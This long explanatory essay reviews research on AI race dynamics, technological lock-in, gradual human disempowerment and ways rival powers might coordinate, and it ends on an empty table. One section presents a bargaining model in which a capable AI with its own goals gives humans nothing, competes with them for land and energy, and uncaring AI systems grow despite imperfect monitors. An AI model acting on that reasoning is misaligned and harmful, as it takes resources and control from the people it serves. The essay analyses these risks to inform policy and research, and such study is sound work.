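If the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup easier and could destroy the liberal democracy the project was supposed to defend.

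Of the dangers of an AI race, war is the most open to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that racing is dangerous, but think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. Rendall and his co-authors also find it hard to imagine either country in the race going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think the risk of war would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

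Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is at least as good as racing when 10p is at least 2p + (1 − p). A state therefore does better on average by holding back if the chance that the other will do the same is above about 11%. This helps explain why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

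This conclusion depends heavily on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be 50% confident that the other would hold back. If winning were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and confidence in the other state would not help. A government that wanted to dominate the world and trusted its engineers to control the AI might value winning that highly. Katzke and Futerman exclude such governments by assuming that states want security above all, but real leaders may also want power or prestige.

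They also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival would race. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad. The United States would then build it. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

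### Whether a lead is worth having

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research. The leader's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, and a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up.

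People who hold this view often conclude that a democracy should get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in a widely read series of essays in 2024. He wrote that if the United States were clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting limits on who could build superintelligence. He also argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead to work on safety. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

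In the 2013 model, a leader with a larger known lead takes more precautions, which gives the safety argument some support. Anthropic provided a small example of a company giving up some of its lead for safety when it delayed its next model.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes too much. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict whose damage the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Katzke and Futerman argue that the plan's aims conflict, because a lead large enough to allow time for safety work would give China a strong reason to attack or steal the technology, while a race close enough to keep China from attacking would leave no time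 for that work.

These objections are strongest against speeding up to create a lead, because the rival may speed up too, leaving both sides about where they were but with less time for safety. They are weaker against keeping an existing lead and using it to slow down.

### Is there a race between the United States and China?

Much of this debate assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He goes further in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, describing the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

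Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, but they invest far less than their American rivals.

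The article also describes how American companies have used the idea of a race. In 2017, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The article's author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the research behind it, so the article does not independently confirm his view. The evidence about Beijing is also indirect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China's internal policy discussions are opaque, and that scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive revisions of its rules. A secret programme might leave little trace in either, though it would be harder to explain why computing power has not been concentrated. Still, Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as accepting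 that AI might at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief about the other side can start a real race. If American officials think China is very unlikely to hold back, they have reason to race, and China then has reason to do the same. Transformer reports a small sign of this from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the US government released an AI plan whose first line declares a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

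Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, American companies are still racing each other, and that race could be either kind of game.

### How rivalry affects caution

Companies and politicians regularly cite competition with China as a reason to avoid safety rules. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". At a US Senate hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". It is hard to tell from such statements how much rivalry influences the people who make them.

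*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

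Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and that each person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

Further analysis of 338 participants showed that the rival's behaviour mattered more. In the most detailed version of the analysis, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 80% higher if the other player had chosen it in the previous round. Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

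Because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. The game also differs from AI development in an important way: an Unsafe choice could hurt only the person who made it. Still, the results suggest that people may copy a rival's risk-taking even when they aren't unusually drawn to risk, which would make the first developer to cut corners especially influential.

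Experts also regard competition as a serious source of danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the study asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years, with each expert rating only the risks they knew about. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush to build and deploy AI for economic or strategic advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

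The experts rated competitive dynamics 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic), tied for the highest score with AI's dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. Their average estimate fell to about 7% if organizations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts, one of the largest reductions in the study.

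A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these are not estimates of the chance that humanity will be destroyed. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, which may have made the group more worried than AI experts in general. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The lower figure is particularly uncertain because the survey did not specify the practical efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

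## How dependence on AI could make society hard to redirect

Companies and governments that are racing to develop AI today could still agree to change course later. But doing so would be harder if hospitals, armies, tax offices and ordinary businesses had come to rely heavily on AI by then.

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change because firms have invested in it, other technologies depend on it and people have arranged their lives around it.

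Scholars now call this Collingridge's dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, seems to fit the pattern. Many of its risks became clear only after companies had released it widely, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

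Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people cite it without engaging with them. He wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes.

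AI only partly shows these signs. The largest data centres are expensive and specialised, but a developer can update or withdraw a model quickly. The way other people have organised their work around the model may be harder to reverse.

### How a small lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled one way a society can become hard to redirect. Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience and users benefit from sharing a standard. Economists call this increasing returns.

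Suppose that newcomers choose between two options. A is worth 10 on its own and B is worth 12, and each existing user of an option adds 0.1 to its value. If A has a users and B has b users, a newcomer compares:

10 + 0.1a with 12 + 0.1b

A is the better choice when 0.1(a − b) is more than 2, so once A leads by more than 20 users, every newcomer picks A and the lead keeps growing. At a lead of 1,000, A is worth 98 more than B to the next newcomer, so a government would have to offer a subsidy of more than that to get the person to pick B. Paying newcomers one at a time to pick B until the lead fell back to 20 would cost about 48,000.

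All the users might still prefer that everyone used B. If 1,000 people use A, each gets 110, and if they all moved to B together, each would get 112, ignoring the cost of moving. As in the stag hunt, nobody gains by moving alone.

If every newcomer valued the options this way, A could win only if it started ahead. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), adopters have different tastes and arrive in random order, so chance can provide the lead. Suppose half of newcomers value the options as above, while the other half value A at 11 and B at 10. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. If A gets 21 users ahead, newcomers who prefer B start choosing A too. If B gets 11 ahead, newcomers who prefer A start choosing B. Overall, A wins about 34% of the time, although B would suit the group better on average.

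The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations can worsen the problem, since people may choose an option because they expect others to. The result is lock-in, where a technology, institution or set of values becomes very hard or impossible to change.

In the model, lock-in depends on benefits that keep growing as more people choose an option. If other users could add at most 1.5 to the value of either option, A would never be worth more than 11.5 to the people who get at least 12 from B, so they would keep choosing B.

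### How common lasting lock-in is

Economists disagree about how often real markets behave like this. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, Margolis and Liebowitz accept that past choices persist and that people sometimes regret choices they made with poor information, but say that neither shows an error the market could have fixed. Such an error would occur only if people stayed with an inferior technology even though they knew of a better one that was worth the cost of switching. Margolis and Liebowitz argue that this requires "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

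Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. In a real market, the owner of B could sell it cheaply to early users, or pay them to take it, and recover the money once B had become the standard.

*Path Dependence*, an overview of the subject in economic history, discusses railway gauges. A railway benefits from using the same track width as its neighbours, so one line cannot easily change alone, even if its owners would prefer another width.

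By 1998, Margolis and Liebowitz had concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets. But they added that less is known outside markets, and much of the concern about AI involves governments, armies and culture. An investor who sees a better way to run a court system cannot buy out the old one. Their distinction also doesn't help much in Collingridge's case, because a society that adopted a harmful technology in good faith may have made no avoidable error but still has to live with the technology.

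### How far institutions already rely on AI

The available figures mostly describe use of AI rather than dependence on it. A company may use AI every day and still be able to manage without it.

The supply of AI to businesses is highly concentrated. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for an estimated 88% of the market in which companies pay to connect their own software to large language models. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that a fault at one supplier could therefore disrupt many companies at once. However, customers may be able to switch between the three, and the estimate covers only that market.

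The Swedish payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI for customer service and then reversed course. In 2024, it reported that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, had dealt with 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and was doing the work of 700 agents. Klarna reduced its workforce, but service suffered in unusual cases. Its chief executive later admitted that the cuts had gone too far, and the company began hiring people again.

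In government, the evidence is mostly individual cases. Albania appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister in 2025, at least on paper. Between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used an automated system to flag welfare claims as high-risk, which contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. In the media, automated ranking already determines what many people see. X, for example, uses a neural network to choose posts for its "For You" feed.

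Klarna's reversal suggests that dependence on AI is still shallow in some industries, but the company could reverse course only because there were people to hire. Chin and colleagues cite evidence that skills can fade. In randomized trials, people who had practised fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of test problems once they lost access to it, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. Doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies also became worse at finding growths without it. The trials measured short-term effects on individuals, so they don't show whether a whole profession would lose its skills.

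### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the broadest account of where growing dependence on AI could lead. The term means a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It does not require a sudden AI takeover or an AI system that seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these large systems have served people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. This is a broader form of the dependence that Dafoe thinks may explain the gains since the Industrial Revolution, and it is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

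Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for more than a century. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI did most of that work, wages would stop being the main way people got money, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that insisted on close human supervision of AI would tend to lose to those that did not, through the same kind of selection that spread farming.

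The change might be hard to see at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. People might also stay rich in absolute terms while making a smaller share of economic decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

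Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Many harmful ones have spread widely, but a belief that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. That limit could weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of culture, partly for one another.

An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and developers trained later models on data that included these posts and articles. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after only a few lines of instructions.

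Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbours. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens, and governments that raise little tax tend to face less pressure to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as a partial preview of what AI could do. AI companies could provide revenue as oil does, while AI systems took over surveillance, policing and much of the military. Elections might continue, but they would put less pressure on a government that could function without public cooperation.

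### How the losses could reinforce each other

Using one of these systems to repair another may only move the problem between them. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

Regulating AI-made culture has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more power over what people read and believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help limit that power, but if AI had distorted public opinion, the distortion would have more influence on the state.

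AI companies could also use their profits to shape policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to prevent limits on automation. If they succeeded, they would gain more revenue and more influence, and people could lose power even if nobody involved wanted that.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and building faster democratic processes. They say nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they think it is still possible to intervene.

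### Objections to the argument

The most direct objection is that people would notice and stop it. They have voted for welfare states, labour laws and environmental rules when markets produced results they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues reply that limits on AI would often be expensive, so companies would try to evade them and countries that adopted them could fall behind. The outcome therefore depends heavily on international coordination, and the argument is weaker for changes a country can make cheaply on its own.

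Others expect well-behaved AI to solve the problem. If everyone had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize. One objection is that the combined result could still be bad even if every system did what its user asked. For example, every company's AI might correctly advise it to replace its staff. But Kulveit and colleagues do not rule this solution out, since they themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Its success would depend largely on whether ordinary people had delegates as capable as those of large firms.

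People could also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, though Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership is not enough when the economy changes quickly. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost power to industrialists. Many of them remained rich for generations, however, so the example only partly supports either view.

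The historical premise is also open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one after oil made it wealthy. Such cases suggest that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But pensioners can vote and live among working relatives, and Norway still relies on human police and soldiers. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all its people, so these cases don't show whether good institutions would survive that change.

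For now, concern about gradual disempowerment rests on arguments from incentives and historical analogies. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate its probability, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement in 2024 was that humanity had a 50% chance of gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result.

### A theorem about mutual dependence

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) turns part of the argument into a bargaining model. Mutualism is biology's term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni examines whether people and AI could sustain such a relationship simply because each had something the other needed.

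In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI, which the model treats as a single party with its own goal, gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach the same welfare with a share of only 1/s. If s rises to 5, they need 20% of the resources.

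The AI produces more if it has more resources or a higher capability, κ. It is fully productive only if humans receive at least a share m, which keeps human labour and institutions going. If they receive less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level. This fraction ranges from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that does not need them.

Suppose that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If it takes everything, it produces κθ. If it leaves humans a share x of at least m, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while humans gain only if x is more than 1/s. A deal that leaves both better off exists only when:

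θ < 1 − max(m, 1/s)

Under the main theorem, if humans need a 20% share and the minimum share is 10%, a deal between humans and the AI is possible until the AI is 80% independent. The AI's capability cancels out, so a more capable AI does not end the relationship unless it also needs people less.

Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them only the 10% needed to keep them working. Their welfare would then be about 0.39, well below the old level, provided they would be even worse off if bargaining broke down.

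Humans might also have leverage because they could damage the AI. Against a fully independent AI, they could keep their old welfare only if they could destroy a larger fraction of its potential output than the share they needed. Suppose they needed a 20% share and could destroy 30 units of output. That would be enough against an AI that could produce 100 units, but not against one that could produce 1,000, because they could destroy only 3% of its output.

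Once both kinds of leverage are gone, humans have to rely on an AI that cares about them. Let α be the weight the AI gives to human welfare and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own output. Leaving humans their 20% costs the AI 0.2κ in output and raises their welfare from 0 to 0.63. The AI will do this only if α is at least:

0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.63)

The required weight is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the weight approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that the AI can always use more resources and human productivity does not keep pace.

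Competition among AI systems could make this care hard to maintain. Suppose caring systems give humans 20% of their resources, uncaring ones give nothing, and each type multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 30% of the resources of each one caught, uncaring systems lose 15% on average. This is less than the 20% that caring systems give away, so uncaring systems become a larger share of the total.

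### What the theorem assumes

Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. New tasks that only people can do might keep appearing, which would leave humans some leverage. Mohseni also models AI as having goals of its own. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and everyone else has to rely on that group's goodwill.

Some economists hope that comparative advantage will protect people. Even if AI were better at every task, its supply would be limited, so it might be worthwhile to leave some work to humans. Mohseni agrees that this would make people useful, but says they would also have to contribute more than the resources they needed. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

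A richer economy could also make humans very cheap to support. Mohseni replies that an AI with no concern for people would still lose a little by supporting them. This is correct within the model, but growth does reduce how much concern the AI would need to have. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, even modest concern might be enough.

Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off than before if an independent AI left them alone, but thinks an AI with open-ended goals would compete with them for land, energy and materials. Laws could protect people's property, but someone would have to enforce them against the AI. If another AI enforced them, that AI's goals would matter just as much.

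### How AI could change what people want

In the cases described so far, people know what they want but lose the power to get it. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability both to set achievable goals and to reach them. By this definition, a society could get everything it asked for and still lose control, if AI had changed its goals in ways it would not have endorsed.

Humanity's goals emerge as billions of people argue, persuade and imitate one another, and no institution sets them. Recommendation systems and chatbots now influence which ideas many people encounter. If these systems favour whatever holds attention, a small bias could add up over many people and years. Society might drift towards goals that few of its members would have chosen on reflection, even if no AI had tried to take control.

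Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative and led them to follow more right-wing accounts. The change lasted after they switched back to a chronological feed. In another experiment, the language model GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates than human opponents when it had basic demographic information about the person it was debating. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that AI tools can shift people's views on policy without their noticing.

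AI might also make people's ideas more alike. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research which found that generative AI improved individuals' creative work but reduced the variety of what the group produced. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that systems designed to reduce conflict could also remove useful disagreements. Feeds optimized for attention raise the opposite concern, that they promote divisive material. Both effects could be real, since a feed and a writing assistant do different things, but their combined effect is hard to predict.

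*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a slower kind of distortion, in which people learn about the world partly through an AI assistant whose picture of it is out of date. If E is the real state of the world, M is the assistant's picture and φ is the proportion of a person's information that comes through the assistant, the person perceives:

(1 − φ)E + φM

Suppose that conditions change from 0 to 10 while an AI assistant still reports them as 0. Someone who gets 80% of their information through the assistant perceives a change to only 2. Their values then adjust more slowly, which gives an assistant that learns from its users less evidence of the change. The assistant could instead speed up this adjustment if it detected changes sooner than people did.

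None of these studies measured a change in the long-term goals of a whole society. Newspapers, churches and television have also shaped what people want, and competing AI systems might push people in different directions. The concern is greater when a few companies supply most of the systems, because the systems' biases are then less likely to cancel out.

### How AI could preserve values for very long periods

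Dependence on AI might last for decades and then end, as earlier ways of organizing society did. But in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could allow an institution to pursue a fixed set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Past institutions changed partly because founders died, successors interpreted the rules differently, and officials quietly ignored orders they disliked. An institution run by AGI could avoid much of this, since it could restore any system whose goals had drifted, as Assadi also noted. It could store a detailed record of its original values, including digital minds that understood them, and consult these in new situations.

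Digital storage makes preserving the records fairly easy. Suppose each copy of a record has an independent 1% chance of an error at a particular point, and the institution uses the version that most copies share. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. Repairing faulty copies before further errors appear keeps the risk low, and storing the copies far apart protects against losing them all in a local disaster.

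An accurate record would be of little use if the institution's AI systems did not follow it, so the argument assumes that developers have solved the problem of making them do so. The institution would also have to be strong enough to defeat any rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could be if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. They argue that such lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen.

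The part about storing information relies on well-understood engineering. It is much less certain that any institution could anticipate every new threat for a million years, or that rival powers would agree to set one up. If they did, the method would preserve an oppressive constitution just as well as one that protected its citizens, so steering society could itself cause lock-in. Later generations might be able to revise the institution's values, but only if its founders had included that in the rules.

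## Three conditions that would make a deliberate choice possible

An institution built to preserve its founders' values would not last long if rivals could overtake it by abandoning those values. Assadi argues that people could escape this pressure in three ways. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let independent actors agree to avoid such practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors.

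None of these conditions would guarantee a deliberate choice. A world government, for example, might have no interest in the distant future or might let harmful competition continue.

### A world government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly wherever people lived, including in space. If it banned a practice, firms could not escape the ban by moving abroad, and no foreign rival could profit by ignoring it.

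Countries might create a world government voluntarily. Assadi points out that today's international bodies mostly rely on weak rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons in violation of their treaties. Such bodies would amount to a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly.

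The push could also come from a movement nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

The other route is conquest, which would be easier if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share of the United States or China, to 95%. But Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 76%.

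Even a very large economic lead might not be enough to conquer a country with nuclear weapons. But if only one nuclear power could reliably block missiles, it might conquer the others without being much richer.

History doesn't clearly show whether any of this will happen. The largest political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, which may suggest that a world state comes next, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the time that remained. While it lasted, it could become a tyranny with no outside rivals.

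### A strong defensive advantage

If attackers could not overcome defenders, a group could keep a way of life that put it at a disadvantage without needing anyone else's agreement. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers survived partly because, for most of history, farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea similarly protected Tokugawa Japan until Perry arrived.

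Defence might one day have a more lasting advantage in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Defence might dominate much earlier if the distances and physics of space favour it, but nobody knows whether they do.

A group that expected such a period could compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, then use its resources for what it valued. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano proposed versions of this idea in 2012 and 2013. If it worked, competition would determine who controlled the resources but not what they eventually did with them. The group would need enough patience to delay its rewards for a very long time. It would also need to keep its original values through centuries of doing whatever helped it win, even though competition tends to undermine them.

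Military safety alone would not be enough either. A community safe from invasion might still lose its young people to richer neighbours, or gradually adopt those neighbours' habits.

### Coordination without a ruler

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, showed that people who share a resource can sometimes avoid ruining it without state management or division into private property. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) that one of the two was necessary.

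One of her cases is Alanya, a town on the Turkish coast. In the early 1970s, about 100 local fishers were competing for the best places to set their nets. The competition raised their costs and led to conflicts, some of them violent. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with rules, and after more than a decade the fishers had a system that worked.

Each September, they listed all the licensed fishers and all the usable sites, which they spaced so that a net at one site did not block fish from reaching the next. They then drew lots for starting positions. Each fisher moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day after the fish reversed their migration. This gave everyone a turn at the best sites.

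SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case record kept at Arizona State University, describes how fishers handled a shortage of fishing sites. In 1983 there were 37 boats and only 34 sites, so some fishers drew no site. They could mend nets or fish with lines until they got one in the rotation.

Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, uses game theory to explain why people kept to systems like this. Suppose that a good site yields 14 and a poor one 6, and that two boats at the same site split the catch. Without rules, both go to the good site and get 7 each, although they would catch 20 in total if they used separate sites. Under a lottery, the fisher who draws the poor site is still tempted to cheat by going to the good one, where he would get 7 instead of 6. But if the rightful user drives off any cheat he notices, and the cheat then catches nothing,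 cheating yields less on average than keeping to the lottery once the chance of detection exceeds about 14%.

In Alanya the chance of detecting a cheat was close to 100%, and detection took no extra effort. A fisher with a right to a good site would be there early in the morning and would find anyone who had taken it. The rotation also helped, because a cheat who stayed at one site would wrong a different neighbour every day. According to Ostrom, the fishers settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

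The state played a supporting role in the system, though Assadi says it required no outside power. National law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and each year the fishers left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local police. Ostrom thinks this made the rules more legitimate, but the fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

Alanya's example may not extend to the whole world. Ostrom deliberately studied small groups, of between 50 and 15,000 people, who shared a resource within one country and depended on it heavily. She left out cases in which a group could do serious harm to outsiders. A race to build AI involves few developers, but its dangers extend to billions of people who have no part in it.

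Even small groups often fail. Acheson (2011) notes that Ostrom's unsuccessful cases include fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. In Bodrum, also on the Turkish coast, small-scale fishermen came into conflict with large operators. SuperSummary's guide to Ostrom's book contrasts the large and varied group there with Alanya's. Alanya's success was temporary. Its rules ended the contest among the fishers but could not protect fishing from the rest of the economy, and by 2005, according to Kaivanto, tourism had completely displaced fishing there.

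Assadi cites the campaign to limit ozone-destroying chemicals, which led to the Montreal Protocol, as a case in which states coordinated successfully without a world government.

### Why rational parties fail to agree

States often fight even though a settlement would have spared both sides the losses of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked how this could happen if their leaders were rational.

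Suppose that two states are in dispute over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them $20. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both sides do better without a war if A gets a share between:

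p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still miss such a deal. One is private information. If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could try to correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply believe the other.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a clearer idea of how well its army could fight. It could not persuade Russia by praising its own forces, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work.

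A state that is unsure what its opponent will accept can reduce the risk of war by offering more. But as Powell (2006) notes, it faces a trade-off between risk and return, since a generous offer may give away more than necessary. A rational leader may accept some risk of war to get a better deal.

The second reason is that states can't make binding commitments, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Suppose the prize is $100 a year for five years, and one state's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 10% after the first year. If it fights now, it can expect half of $500 minus the $20 cost, or $230. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most $100 in the first year. After that, war would be worth only $20 to the weakened state, so the rival has no reason to leave it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most $120 to it. The rival would promise a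 larger share to avoid the war, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

Fearon sees this problem in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise later. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

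A first-strike advantage makes peaceful deals harder to sustain, because each side needs a larger share to resist attacking first. If $100 is at stake and fighting would cost each side $20, the stable deals are as follows.

| Attacker's chance of winning | What one side can receive in a stable deal |
|---|---|
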